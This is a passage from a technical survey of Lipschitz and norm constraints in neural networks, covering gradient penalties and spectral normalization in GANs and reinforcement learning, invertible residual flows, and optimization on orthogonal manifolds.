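to the training error, where ∇D(x) is the gradient of the critic's score with respect to the image. The penalty pulls the length toward 1 from both sides because the best critic has slope 1 almost everywhere on the two distributions. Gulrajani and colleagues tested it on 200 randomly chosen architectures with 32 × 32 ImageNet pictures. They measured quality by the inception score, which is high when an image classifier is confident about each picture and finds many different classes overall. With a threshold of 5.0, 147 architectures succeeded only with the Wasserstein loss and gradient penalty,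 42 succeeded with the classic GAN as well, and none succeeded only with the classic GAN. They had picked the range of architectures to show the method at work, so these counts do not estimate its advantage in general.

The gradient penalty restricts the function and leaves the weight matrices free, so it avoids wasting capacity as clipping does. It takes more computation, since each update needs an additional forward and backward pass through the critic, and it gives no Lipschitz bound. *Improving the Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2018) argues that the penalty takes effect only at the sampled points and leaves large regions unchecked. Those points also move whenever the generator changes. In *Training Wasserstein GANs without gradient penalties* (2021), Kwon, Kim and colleagues reported that standard methods failed to enforce the Lipschitz constraint in their experiments, whereas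 their own method, derived from optimal transport theory, succeeded.

### The gradient of a normalized weight

*Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*, by Takeru Miyato and colleagues, proposed a limit on the discriminator's weights that holds for all inputs. In each training step, one round of power iteration gives unit vectors u and v and the estimate σ = vᵀWu of the spectral norm of a weight matrix W. The discriminator computes its scores with W̄ = W/σ. The optimizer updates W itself, using a gradient that includes the effect of the division, so W can grow freely while W̄ has spectral norm 1, up to the error in σ.

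The division changes the gradient in an instructive way. Let G be the gradient with respect to W̄, and let dW be a small change in W. When u and v are the top singular vectors, rotating them slightly does not change σ to first order, so dσ = vᵀ(dW)u. The quotient rule then gives dW̄ = (dW − W̄ dσ)/σ. Multiplying this entry by entry with G and adding up gives the change in the training error, and from it the gradient with respect to W:

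(1/σ)(G − c·vuᵀ), where c is the sum of the entrywise products of G and W̄.

The second term acts only along the top singular direction. Take the earlier matrix W with singular values 3 and 1, so that W̄ has 1 and ⅓, and suppose that raising either singular value of W̄ would reduce the error equally fast. A gradient step that ignored the division would raise both by the same amount, say 1. Then c is −4/3, and the actual step changes the singular values of W by −1/9 and +1/3. The division would undo any increase in the top value. The step lowers it slightly because a smaller σ makes the second singular value of W̄ larger. Miyato and colleagues interpret the term as an adaptive penalty that keeps a layer from becoming too sensitive in one direction.

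The gradient is also perpendicular to W, because rescaling W does not change W̄. Small steps of plain gradient descent therefore never shrink the Frobenius norm of W. If σ grows with this norm, the factor 1/σ gradually makes the updates smaller.

### Scores on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Miyato and colleagues compared methods on CIFAR-10 using the inception score and the Fréchet inception distance (FID). FID measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better. Real images had an inception score of 11.24 and an FID of 7.8. All the discriminators in the table are ordinary convolutional networks. The hinge loss ignores images that the discriminator already scores correctly by a large enough margin.

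| Method | Inception score | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Weight clipping | 6.41 | 42.6 |
| Gradient penalty, Wasserstein loss | 6.68 | 40.2 |
| Gradient penalty, classic loss | 6.93 | 37.7 |
| Rows of length 1 (weight normalization) | 6.84 | 34.7 |
| Layer normalization | 7.19 | 33.9 |
| Penalty toward orthonormal weights | 7.40 | 29.0 |
| Spectral normalization, classic loss | 7.42 | 29.3 |
| Spectral normalization, hinge loss | 7.58 | 25.5 |

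Spectral normalization clearly outperformed clipping and the gradient penalty here, and it kept working at high learning rates and momentum where the Wasserstein GAN with gradient penalty failed. It outperformed the orthonormality penalty only slightly. On STL-10, a more varied set of pictures, the orthonormality penalty scored higher after the same number of updates, 8.56 against 8.28. The orthonormality penalty did worse when the discriminator's final layer was wider, possibly because it forces the layer to use every dimension. With residual networks and the hinge loss, spectral normalization scored 8.22 on CIFAR-10, against 7.92 for the orthonormality penalty. Training with spectral normalization took 10–20% longer than with weight normalization on CIFAR-10, and hardly longer than with no normalization on STL-10, where the images are larger.

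On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes at 128 × 128 pixels, training collapsed early both without normalization and with layer normalization. Training with the orthonormality penalty stopped improving after about 20,000 updates, while spectral normalization reached an inception score of 21.1. This was a notable result at the time for a single generator and discriminator, but it was far below the score of about 197 that a later paper measured for real ImageNet images.

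These experiments are weaker evidence about Lipschitz bounds than they first appear. Most of them used the classic or hinge loss, neither of which needs a 1-Lipschitz critic to be well defined. The discriminators were also not provably 1-Lipschitz, because the method normalizes the reshaped kernel of each convolution rather than the convolution itself. In the CIFAR-10 discriminator, each of the four 3 × 3 layers can still stretch its input up to threefold, and each of the three stride-2 4 × 4 layers up to twofold. Multiplying these factors gives a Lipschitz bound of 3⁴ × 2³ = 648 for the discriminator.

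### Exploding and vanishing gradients

The gradients with respect to the weights may better explain the gains. Lin, Sekar and Fanti (2020), in *Why Spectral Normalization Stabilizes GANs*, analysed a discriminator without biases, with ReLU activations and all spectral norms at most 1. The gradient for one weight matrix is the product of two vectors, the layer's input and the signal passed back from the output. No layer can lengthen either vector, so the gradient's Frobenius norm is at most ‖x‖, the length of the image vector. For all L layers together, it is at most √L‖x‖. In their test on handwritten digits, some layers had extremely large gradients throughout training without normalization, while normalization kept every layer's gradient within the bound.

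Gradients can also vanish if the weights are too small. The standard remedy, LeCun initialization, gives the starting weights of a neuron with n inputs a variance of 1/n, so that signals keep their typical size. Lin and colleagues proved that spectral normalization has a similar effect on a random matrix. The squared Frobenius norm of an m × n matrix with spectral norm 1 is at most the smaller of m and n, so its average squared entry, and therefore the variance of its weights, is at most 1 divided by the larger. For Gaussian weights, the variance is below this limit by no more than a logarithmic factor. LeCun initialization sets the variance only at the start, but Lin and colleagues found that the normalized weights stayed within this limit during training.

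They compared dividing a convolution's weights by the layer's true spectral norm with dividing them by the spectral norm of the reshaped kernel, which is never larger. On CIFAR-10, using the true norm gave vanishing gradients and poor images. When they multiplied the weights normalized this way by 1.75, the inception score, gradients and weight variances all became similar to those of the reshaped-kernel method. That method thus seems to succeed because it gives the weights a favourable scale rather than because it enforces a correct bound.

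Lin and colleagues then averaged the norms of two different reshapings of the kernel and tuned the scale, which lowered the FID from 31.4 to 26.9 on CIFAR-10 and from 75.1 to 69.0 on ImageNet. Averaging without tuning the scale gave an FID of 265 on ImageNet. They acknowledge that other mechanisms may contribute to the stability of spectral normalization, but these results make it hard to attribute that stability to the value 1 itself.

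### Reinforcement learning without the constraint

Deep reinforcement learning provides a sharper test, because researchers have separated spectral normalization's effect on the updates from its effect on the function the network computes. The network learns from rewards, such as points in a video game. The DQN method trains it to estimate the value of each action, which is the total future reward, with later rewards counting for less. Training moves each estimate toward the reward just received plus the value that an older copy of the network assigns to the next state. This target keeps changing during training, as it does in a GAN.

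Gogianu, Berariu and colleagues (2021), in *Spectral Normalisation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that normalizing every layer made agents worse. This is unsurprising, since an action's true value can change abruptly. In Pong, the same action may matter little at one moment and lose the point a moment later. They therefore usually normalized only the second-to-last layer, which has the most weights. This raised DQN's average score over 54 Atari games from 358 to 720, on a scale where a human player scores 100. It raised C51, which predicts a distribution of future rewards, from 779 to 1,073. Rainbow, which adds five other refinements to C51, had a published score of 855. Part of the lead over Rainbow comes from the implementation, because their C51 scored well above the published figures of 523 and 633 even without normalization.

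To test whether smoothness explained the gain, they trained 2,400 agents on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, and measured each network's steepest slope during play. Normalized networks were often no smoother than ordinary ones, and some were less smooth but still played better. The link between smoothness and score was strong in Space Invaders and absent in Breakout. A carefully tuned gradient penalty, which targets smoothness directly, made no difference at best and usually hurt performance.

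Gogianu and colleagues then left the network unconstrained and divided only its gradients by ρ, the product of the spectral norms of the chosen layers. This recovered the gain from spectral normalization. It worked even when ρ included all hidden layers, whereas networks with spectral normalization on all hidden layers failed to train.

The reason lies in the optimizer, Adam, which scales gradients in the same way as AdamW. The scaled gradient is m/(√s + ε), where m is a weight's averaged gradient, √s is the gradient's typical size and ε is a small constant. Dividing all gradients by a slowly changing ρ gives

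(m/ρ)/(√s/ρ + ε) = m/(√s + ρε).

If ε were zero, the division would have no effect. With a positive ε, the steps get smaller as ρ grows, and the differences in scaling between weights shrink. Multiplying ε by ρ worked about as well. Most of the benefit in these agents therefore came from a better schedule of updates, which requires no Lipschitz bound. The evidence for this explanation comes from MinAtar and one family of methods. *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training* (2023) brought the analysis back to GANs. There, a normalized discriminator avoided regions with very large or very small gradients, and the effect of normalization depended strongly on the optimizer's settings.

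### Gradient penalties in recent generators

Some of the strongest recent GANs rely on gradient penalties instead. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) introduced R3GAN, which has no normalization layers. It uses two penalties on the squared length of the discriminator's gradient, R1 at real images and R2 at generated ones. Both pull the slope toward 0, whereas the earlier gradient penalty pulled it toward 1. Once the generator matches the data, a discriminator with nonzero slope would push it away, so training with the earlier penalty does not converge. Huang and colleagues proved convergence only for training that starts close enough to the point where the generator matches the data.

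Their experiments show why the location of a penalty matters. On a test set with 1,000 distinct kinds of image, training with R1 alone diverged as the gradient at generated images exploded. Training with both penalties was stable. It produced all 1,000 kinds with R3GAN's loss, which compares each generated image with a real one, and 693 with the classic loss. On a standard set of faces at 256 × 256 pixels, R3GAN reached an FID of 2.75, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2, an earlier GAN that uses R1. On 64 × 64 ImageNet, its FID was 2.09, slightly better than the 2.23 of EDM, a diffusion model that needs 79 network evaluations per image where R3GAN needs one. The results show that a strong generator can do without spectral normalization, but Huang and colleagues did not test whether adding it to the same design would help or hurt.

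Researchers have also used other methods to address instability in larger GANs. In *Scalable GANs with Transformers*, Hyun, Lee and Heo (2025) adjusted the learning rate to the network's width and trained on intermediate outputs as well as final ones. Their model, which generates each image in a single step, reached an FID of 2.18 on 256 × 256 ImageNet.

Smaller, applied projects still use spectral normalization. *Physics-informed, Generative Adversarial Design of Funicular Shells* (2026) applies it to a discriminator for structural designs. *Generating Heterogeneous 3D Geological Microstructures from 2D Images* (2026) combines it with the R1 penalty. The two can be combined because spectral normalization limits the weight matrices, while the R1 penalty flattens the discriminator's score around real images.

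## Spectral norm limits that make residual networks invertible

Spectral normalization helped GANs even though many of their layers could exceed the intended norm. Such errors matter much more in invertible residual networks, where a norm limit below 1 guarantees that each block's input can be recovered from its output. Without that limit, two different inputs might give the same output. Researchers developed these networks mainly as normalizing flows, which are generative models that can calculate the probability density of any image.

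A normalizing flow is an invertible function f that turns an image x into a list of numbers z of the same length. Training adjusts f until the training images turn into what look like random draws from a standard normal distribution. To generate an image, one draws a random z and applies the inverse of f. The density of an image follows from the change-of-variables formula,

ln p(x) = ln q(f(x)) + ln |det J(x)|,

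where q is the normal density and J(x), the Jacobian, is the matrix of partial derivatives of f at x. The absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which f changes volumes near x. For example, f(x) = 1.5x stretches an interval of length 1 to length 1.5. The short interval must hold all the probability of the long one, so the density at x is 1.5 times the normal density at 1.5x. Training maximizes the average of ln p(x) over the training images.

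For a general function of d numbers, computing the determinant takes time proportional to d³. For a 32 × 32 colour image, d = 3,072, so this takes about 29 billion operations. Flows such as Real NVP and Glow therefore use coupling layers, which leave half of the numbers unchanged and use a network to compute from that half how to multiply and shift the rest. A coupling layer is easy to undo, and its determinant is the product of the multipliers, but its rigid form excludes ordinary architectures. *Invertible Residual Networks* (Behrmann, Grathwohl and colleagues, 2018) showed that a standard residual network can serve as a flow if it obeys a norm limit, and named the result i-ResNet.

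### Why the block has an inverse

Let F(x) = x + g(x) be a residual block in which g has Lipschitz constant L < 1. To invert it for a given output y, we need an x with x = y − g(x). Start from x₀ = y and repeatedly compute

xₙ₊₁ = y − g(xₙ).

The distance between xₙ₊₁ and xₙ is ‖g(xₙ) − g(xₙ₋₁)‖, which is at most L times the previous distance. The steps therefore shrink at least as fast as 1, L, L² and so on. Their sum is finite, so the sequence converges to some x, which solves the equation because g is continuous. The solution is unique, since any two solutions a and b satisfy ‖a − b‖ = ‖g(a) − g(b)‖ ≤ L‖a − b‖, which is possible only if a = b. This argument is the Banach fixed-point theorem.

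With g(x) = 0.5x and y = 3, the iterates are 3, 1.5, 2.25 and 1.875. They converge to 2, and each step halves the error. The proof fails if L = 1. For example, when g(x) = −x, the block maps every input to 0 and so cannot be inverted. The condition L < 1 is sufficient but not necessary. When g(x) = 3x, the block computes 4x, which is invertible, although the iteration diverges.

The addition rule gives the block a Lipschitz bound of 1 + L. For the inverse, the triangle inequality gives

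‖F(a) − F(b)‖ ≥ ‖a − b‖ − ‖g(a) − g(b)‖ ≥ (1 − L)‖a − b‖.

The block multiplies every distance by at least 1 − L, so its inverse has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/(1 − L). For L = 0.5, the bounds are 1.5 for the block and 2 for its inverse. Inversion can also take longer when L is larger. Reducing the error a thousandfold takes at most 10 steps for L = 0.5 and 66 for L = 0.9.

### Holding the convolutions below 1

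In an i-ResNet for images, g consists of three convolutions separated by activations with slope at most 1. Behrmann and colleagues limited the spectral norm of each convolution to a constant c below 1, so the product bound on g's Lipschitz constant is c³, or 0.729 for c = 0.9. They ran power iteration on the convolution itself rather than on the reshaped kernel, and rescaled the weights only when the estimate exceeded c.

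Power iteration can underestimate the spectral norms. If this leaves the Lipschitz constant of g above 1, the fixed-point iteration may diverge, and two images may share the same z. The formula for p(x) then no longer gives a valid density. With c = 0.9, the true norms can exceed their estimates by up to 11% before the guarantee fails. After training, Behrmann and colleagues checked their networks with the Fourier method of Sedghi and colleagues and found every norm below 1. In comparable networks without the limit, roughly two thirds of the layers had norms clearly above 1. The fixed-point iteration failed to recover CIFAR-10 images from such a network, although it did recover handwritten digits from one trained on MNIST.

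*Transferability and interpretability of vibrational normalizing-flow coordinates* (2025) describes a flow for molecular vibrations whose hidden layers have only eight units, so an SVD can cap the singular values directly, which is safer than estimating them by power iteration. The image adapters in *Semantic Latent Alignment for Flow Matching with Invertible Bi-Lipschitz Adapters* (2026) instead use upper bounds on the norm: the Frobenius norm for 1 × 1 convolutions and the sum of the kernel's absolute values for convolutions that treat each channel separately. These bounds guarantee the limit after every update without power iteration, but the true norms may be well below it, which restricts the layers more than necessary.

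### Estimating the log-determinant

The norm limit also makes the determinant manageable. For a residual block, the Jacobian is I + J, where J now denotes the Jacobian of g. Its determinant is always positive, and its logarithm equals the series

ln det(I + J) = tr J − tr J²/2 + tr J³/3 − …,

where the trace, tr, is the sum of the diagonal entries. The series converges because the spectral norm of J is below 1. For g(x) = 0.5x, it is 0.5 − 0.125 + 0.042 − 0.016 + …, which tends to ln 1.5, or about 0.405.

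Computing J in full would still be slow, but a random vector v can be used to estimate the traces. If the entries of v are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the average of vᵀAv is the trace of A, because the off-diagonal terms average to zero. Each further power of J requires one more multiplication of a vector by J, which takes about as long as evaluating g.

Behrmann and colleagues stopped the series after five terms when training on CIFAR-10. For a slope of 0.5, the five-term sum is 0.407, which is close to the true value. For a slope of 0.9, it is 0.692 instead of 0.642, and for −0.9 it is −1.83 instead of −2.30. In one dimension, the sum overestimates the logarithm for every nonzero slope, and the error grows as the slope gets steeper. Training can therefore raise the estimated density by making g steeper, without fitting the data better.

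Chen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Residual Flows for Invertible Generative Modeling*, observed a severe form of this problem when they trained a larger i-ResNet on CIFAR-10 with the truncated series. Its estimated score fell below 0.8 bits per dimension, where lower is better, while the true score fluctuated above 3.66 and never seemed to settle.

Residual Flows stops the series at a random point and corrects for the omitted terms. It divides each term by the probability of reaching it, so the average over all stopping points equals the full sum. In practice, the program computes two terms and then at least one more, with a coin flip after each additional term determining whether it continues. For a slope of 0.5, the first three terms add up to 0.417, and half of all runs stop there. In the other half, the fourth term counts double, which brings the sum to 0.385, and a quarter of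 all runs stop there. The fifth term counts four times, and so on. The average result is 0.405, and a run uses four terms on average, fewer than the five to ten of the truncated method.

An unbiased estimate can still be noisy. With a slope of 0.9, the ratio of each weighted term to the one before it approaches 1.8, so an estimate from a rare long run of coin flips can be far off. For their reported results, Chen and colleagues therefore computed 20 terms before starting the coin flips, which made the noise negligible.

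Two other changes helped with training. The gradient of the log-determinant was computed from its own series, so memory use did not grow with the number of terms. The LipSwish activation, x · sigmoid(βx)/1.1, replaced ELU. Training needs second derivatives because the density contains first derivatives, and ELU's second derivative is zero wherever its slope is 1.

### Density results

Bits per dimension is −log₂ p(x) divided by d. It is roughly the number of bits that an ideal compression scheme based on the model would need for each stored number, which takes 8 bits uncompressed. In the table, FFJORD is a flow that solves a differential equation, and Flow++ is a refined coupling flow. ImageNet 32 and 64 are versions of ImageNet with images reduced to 32 and 64 pixels per side.

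| Model | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet 32 | ImageNet 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real NVP | 1.06 | 3.49 | 4.28 | 3.98 |
| Glow | 1.05 | 3.35 | 4.09 | 3.81 |
| FFJORD | 0.99 | 3.40 | – | – |
| Flow++ | – | 3.29 | – | – |
| i-ResNet | 1.06 | 3.45 | – | – |
| Residual Flow | 0.97 | 3.28 | 4.01 | 3.76 |

Pixel values are whole numbers, so flows add a little noise to them to obtain a continuous density. All these results use uniform noise. With learned noise, Flow++ reached 3.08 on CIFAR-10, better than Residual Flow.

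The improvement from 3.45 to 3.28 came mostly from training a larger network. On the original architecture, the unbiased estimator lowered the score only to 3.40, and adding LipSwish lowered it to 3.39. The larger network, on which the truncated series had failed, reached 3.32 with the unbiased estimator and 3.28 after adding LipSwish. Chen and colleagues also raised the norm limit from 0.90 to 0.98, which leaves only a 2% margin for errors in the norm estimates, so they ran power iteration until the estimate almost stopped changing.

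Residual Flow estimated densities well, but a Wasserstein GAN with gradient penalty produced better images as measured by FID. On CIFAR-10, the GAN had an FID of 36.4, compared with 46.4 for Residual Flow, 46.9 for Glow and 65.0 for i-ResNet.

Spectral normalization also slowed training. In Behrmann and colleagues' tests, it raised the time for one training step of a classifier from 0.2 to 0.5 seconds. A generative i-ResNet took about 2.6 times as long per training step as Glow. Inverting the network took 5 to 20 iterations to reach a visually perfect result, and each iteration took as long as a forward pass.

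### The price in depth

A residual block whose residual branch has Lipschitz constant L < 1 stretches distances by a factor of less than 2, so m blocks stretch them by less than 2ᵐ. A flow that must stretch distances in some region a thousandfold therefore needs at least 10 blocks, however wide they are. With L = 0.729, it needs at least 13. In *Implicit Normalizing Flows*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2021) proved that if the target function stretches all distances within a ball of radius r by at least K, then m blocks differ from it by at least r(K − 2ᵐ)/2 somewhere in the ball. With K = 10, r = 1 and three blocks, that error is at least 1.

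Such stretching is necessary when the data have sharp edges. A checkerboard, for example, occupies a limited area with abrupt boundaries, while the normal distribution extends without limit. In *On the expressivity of bi-Lipschitz normalizing flows*, Vérine, Negrevergne and colleagues (2021) identified several distributions that are hard for any flow with bounds in both directions to approximate, and proved lower bounds on the error of the best approximation.

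Classification shows more directly how much the limit hurts performance, because it involves no log-determinant. Behrmann and colleagues found that a limit of 0.9 raised the CIFAR-10 error of a network with several dozen blocks only from 6.69% to 6.78%, while a limit of 0.5 raised it to 8.71%. Lu and colleagues found that a limit of 0.9 raised the error from 6.61% to 8.39% in a much shallower network similar to ResNet-18. The networks also differed in other ways, but the results fit the theory that additional blocks can make up for the limit on each one.

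Lu and colleagues proposed implicit flows, in which each block applies one residual map and then the inverse of another. The output z solves z + h(z) = x + g(x), where g and h both have Lipschitz constants below 1. If h has Lipschitz constant L, the inverse can stretch distances by up to 1/(1 − L), which grows without bound as L approaches 1. With g(x) = 0.5x and h(z) = −0.9z, the equation becomes 0.1z = 1.5x, so a single block computes z = 15x. An ordinary residual flow would need four blocks. However, even the forward direction of an implicit flow requires an iterative solver.

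The measured gain was much smaller than one might expect from this example. With a limit of 0.9 and small networks of equal size, implicit flows reached 3.452 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.469 for residual flows. With a limit of 0.6, the scores were 3.814 and 3.820. The smaller gap is unsurprising, because 1/(1 − L) exceeds 1 + L by less when L is smaller. The benefit was clearer in classification, where, at a limit of 0.9, implicit blocks cut the error from 8.39% to 7.41%.

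Perugachi-Diaz, Tomczak and Bhulai (2021), in *Invertible DenseNets with Concatenated LipSwish*, kept the limit on each block and tried to use it more efficiently. Each layer inside g passes on its input alongside the transformed version. If the two parts have Lipschitz constants K₁ and K₂, the layer has the bound √(K₁² + K₂²), and dividing by this number brings the bound back to 1. They also joined LipSwish(x) and LipSwish(−x) into one activation, so that a signal in the flat part of one copy still has a steep slope in the other. A direct calculation gives this pair a bound of 1.004, compared with √2 from the general formula, so rescaling shrinks the signal much less. With about as many parameters as Residual Flow, this network scored 3.25 on CIFAR-10 and 3.98 on ImageNet 32, an improvement of 0.03 on both.

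*Invertible Monotone Operators for Normalizing Flows* (2022) loosens the limit in another way, by using a 1-Lipschitz network to define a monotone map whose slope can be much larger than 1. It reports better density estimates than comparable flows.

### Inverses that fail numerically

A mathematically invertible function can still lose information when computed, because of rounding. If a coupling layer multiplies a number by 0.1 and adds 0.123456789, then after eight such layers the original number contributes a hundred-millionth of its value to the result, which is about the size of a rounding error in 32-bit arithmetic. Inverting the layers multiplies that rounding error by 10⁸. In general, the Lipschitz constant of the inverse bounds how much it magnifies an error in the output z.

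*Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks* (Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues, 2020) proves that coupling layers that only shift have Lipschitz bounds in both directions, while those that also multiply have none that hold for all inputs. The paper also tests Glow and Residual Flow models trained on CIFAR-10 by passing images forward and trying to recover them. The table gives the share of images with infinite reconstruction error and the average error over the rest.

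| Input | Glow, infinite | Glow, error | Residual Flow, infinite | Residual Flow, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 0.00006 | 0% | 0.029 |
| House numbers | 0% | 0.00006 | 0% | 0.073 |
| Textures | 37% | 0.078 | 0% | 0.020 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 39% | 0.16 | 0% | 0.035 |
| Uniform noise | 100% | – | 0% | 0.017 |

Glow's inverse was far more accurate on familiar images, probably because it needs no iteration, but it could fail completely on unfamiliar ones. This matters for proposals to detect unusual inputs by their low density, because the density formula does not apply where the inverse fails. Residual Flow stayed stable throughout. Its worst-case bound does not fully explain this stability, since it allows the inverse of just ten blocks with L = 0.729 to magnify errors about 470,000 times.

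Training a flow discourages unstable inverses, because the log-determinant in its objective is the sum of the logarithms of the Jacobian's singular values and falls steeply when one approaches zero. However, it does so only near the training images. Local stability is enough for some purposes, such as recomputing a layer's input from its output to save memory in training. For a coupling classifier whose reconstruction error had become infinite, Behrmann and colleagues added a penalty on the slopes of the map and its inverse at sampled points. The error fell to about 0.001, and accuracy stayed at around 89%. Where the inverse must work for every input, they recommended architectures such as Residual Flows.

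### Use in 2025 and 2026

Residual flows are no longer competitive as image generators. According to *Image Generation Models* (2026), attention shifted away from flows in general around 2022 because they often produced worse images than diffusion and autoregressive models. Flows have since partly recovered, which *SRC-Flow* (2026) attributes to transformer flows such as TARFlow. These process an image in sequence and transform each part using only the earlier parts, which makes the map invertible without a norm limit. *Normalizing Flows with Iterative Denoising* (Chen, Gu et al., 2026) reported that a successor of TARFlow was competitive on ImageNet at resolutions of up to 256 pixels.

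Norm-limited residual networks are still used where a guaranteed inverse matters more than image quality. *How Regularization Terms Make Invertible Neural Networks Bayesian Point Estimators* (2025) describes them as competitive for inverse problems, which involve reconstructing an unknown signal from indirect measurements. In its experiments, 10 to 20 fixed-point iterations were usually enough to compute the inverse. *Certified Feedforward Tracking for Unknown Nonlinear Systems via Invertible Neural Networks* (2026) trains an i-ResNet to predict how a machine responds to a control signal, then inverts it to find the signal that should produce a desired motion. Theorists also still use i-ResNets as a test case. *Expressivity of Bi-Lipschitz Normalizing Flows* (2026) compares them with diffusion models on low-dimensional distributions, because i-ResNets have the bounds in both directions that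 its theorems assume.

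## Optimizing weights on the Stiefel and orthogonal manifolds

Residual flows cap the largest singular value of a weight matrix and leave the others free. A stricter constraint holds every singular value at 1. The possible benefit is clearest in recurrent networks, which read a sequence one element at a time and multiply their internal state by the same weight matrix at every step. If the matrix stretches some direction by 1.1, a signal can grow almost 14,000-fold in 100 steps. If all its singular values are 0.9, every signal shrinks to less than 0.003% of its size. During training, the gradient passes back through the same steps and explodes or vanishes in the same way, so the network learns little from events early in the sequence.

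An orthogonal matrix is a square matrix with orthonormal columns, so multiplying a signal by it or its transpose any number of times leaves the signal's length unchanged. Arjovsky, Shah and Bengio used this property in *Unitary Evolution Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016), with unitary matrices, the complex-number counterpart of orthogonal ones. *Distributed Retraction-Free and Communication-Efficient Optimization on the Stiefel Manifold* (2025) cites their work for the claim that such constraints keep gradients stable. The constraints apply only to the weights, so an activation with slope below 1 can still shrink gradients.

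### Steps that keep the columns orthonormal

An ordinary gradient step destroys orthogonality, so the optimizer needs to know which steps preserve it. Let W have orthonormal columns, which means WᵀW = I, and add a small matrix A. Then

(W + A)ᵀ(W + A) = I + (WᵀA + AᵀW) + AᵀA.

The last term is second order in A, so to first order the columns stay orthonormal exactly when WᵀA + AᵀW = 0. This condition says that WᵀA is skew-symmetric, meaning that transposing it flips its sign. The matrices A that satisfy it form the tangent space at W. For a 1,024 × 1,024 orthogonal matrix, the tangent space has 523,776 dimensions, just under half of the 1,048,576 without the constraint.

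The gradient G usually has a part outside the tangent space. Every matrix of the form WS with S symmetric is perpendicular to the tangent space, so the optimizer can subtract such a matrix from G until the tangent condition holds. Substituting G − WS into the condition gives S = sym(WᵀG), where sym averages a matrix with its transpose. The projected gradient is thus

G − W·sym(WᵀG),

and Franz Louis Cesista proves in a 2025 blog post that this is the orthogonal projection of G onto the tangent space.

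### Retractions and their costs

A tangent step still leaves the manifold slightly because of the term AᵀA. If the step has singular values of 0.1, the new matrix has singular values of √1.01, or about 1.005. A retraction removes this excess. The table gives four common retractions for a square matrix W and a step AW, where A is skew-symmetric. The last column shows the result when W is the 2×2 identity and A has rows (0, −0.5) and (0.5, 0).

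| Retraction | New matrix | Main operation | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | exp(A)W | matrix exponential | 28.6° |
| Cayley | (I − A/2)⁻¹(I + A/2)W | matrix inverse | 28.1° |
| Polar | msign(W + AW) | inverse square root | 26.6° |
| QR | Q factor of W + AW | orthogonalizing the columns in turn | 26.6° |

The retractions agree to first order, so they differ less for smaller steps. With a step of 0.1 instead of 0.5, all four angles lie between 5.71° and 5.73°.

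Each of these operations takes more computation than a few matrix multiplications. Ablin and Peyré (2021), in *Fast and accurate optimization on the orthogonal manifold without retraction*, proved that no retraction can be a polynomial in A. A polynomial P(A) would have to satisfy P(A)P(A)ᵀ = I for every A, but the highest powers in that product cannot cancel, so P would have to be constant. Practical programs usually approximate retractions with polynomials anyway, and Ablin and Peyré cite Li, Li and Todorovic (2020) on the Cayley transform as an example. For a matrix with p columns and many more rows, the Cayley retraction only requires inverting a 2p × 2p matrix.

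Ablin and Peyré found the polar retraction orders of magnitude slower than the others on a GPU and left it out of their network experiments. But it computes a matrix sign, so the fast approximations developed for Muon now make it practical. It also corrects errors already present in W, whereas the exponential and Cayley retractions multiply W by a new orthogonal matrix, so rounding errors accumulate over many steps. *Making LoRA Identifiable* (2026) uses the polar retraction to keep the rows of a small added weight matrix orthonormal throughout fine-tuning.

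Lezcano-Casado and Martínez-Rubio (2019) avoided the retraction by writing W as exp(A) and using an ordinary optimizer to adjust the skew-symmetric matrix A. Every such A gives an orthogonal W, but each training step requires computing the gradient through a matrix exponential. Ablin and Peyré tested this method with Adam or a similar optimizer. On handwritten digits, it reached the lowest test error but was about ten times slower than methods with retractions. On CIFAR-10, it did not reach high accuracy.

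How much these costs matter depends on the architecture. A recurrent network usually has one orthogonal matrix, which it uses many times, so computing the gradient takes far longer than the retraction. An MLP or convolutional network may have an orthogonal matrix in every layer, and the retractions can then take most of the training time.

### The landing method

Ablin and Peyré's landing method lets the weights leave the manifold and draws them back gradually. For a square W, each step subtracts η times

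skew(GWᵀ)W + λ(WWᵀ − I)W,

where skew(M) is half the difference between M and its transpose, η is the learning rate and λ is a positive constant. On the manifold, the first term equals the projected gradient. The second is the gradient of a penalty on the distance from orthogonality. Computing both takes three matrix multiplications.

The second term changes each singular value σ to σ − ηλ(σ³ − σ). With η = 0.3 and λ = 1, a value of 1.1 falls to 1.031 after one step and 1.011 after two. With ηλ = ½, the formula becomes 1.5σ − 0.5σ³, a Newton–Schulz step. The landing method thus spreads an approximate retraction over many training steps.

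The landing method differs from adding the penalty to the training error and following the combined gradient. Suppose W is a single number σ, raising it reduces the error at rate 1, and λ = 1. The penalized optimum then satisfies σ³ − σ = 1, which gives σ ≈ 1.32. The landing method does not settle there, because it discards the part of the training error's gradient that would stretch W. More generally, its update is the sum of a skew-symmetric matrix and a symmetric one, multiplied by W. If W is invertible, the update is zero only when both matrices are zero, which means that W is orthogonal and the projected gradient is zero.

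During training, W stays slightly off the manifold. Ablin and Peyré estimated informally that the typical error is about ηa²/(2λ), where a is the typical size of skew(GWᵀ), and they observed errors close to this. They also limited the step size to bound how far W could move from the manifold, but their usual setting guarantees only that singular values stay below about 1.55, which gives a product bound of 82 over ten layers. A certificate would therefore need a final projection or the actual norms of the trained matrices.

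On a graphics processor, one landing step took about an eighth as long as a step with a retraction. The gain was smaller in full training runs, where landing was about 50% faster on a small digit classifier and on ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10. The digit classifier used only four images per step, which favours landing. With larger batches the advantage shrank, because computing the gradient took up more of the time. Landing also has a slower proven convergence rate than gradient descent with retractions, although both needed a similar number of steps on a matrix-fitting problem with a known solution.

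The 2025 paper on communication-efficient optimization and *Retraction-Free Decentralized Non-convex Optimization with Orthogonal Constraints* (2024) extend the landing algorithm to computations spread over several machines. Certified classifiers need orthogonal layers, but most of these image experiments constrain kernel matrices, which does not make the convolutions themselves orthogonal.

### Manifold Muon

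Muon limits the spectral norm of each update but ignores the tangent condition. Manifold Muon, which Jeremy Bernstein presented in Thinking Machines Lab's *Modular Manifolds* in 2025, combines the two. It looks for the matrix A that reduces the training error fastest, to first order:

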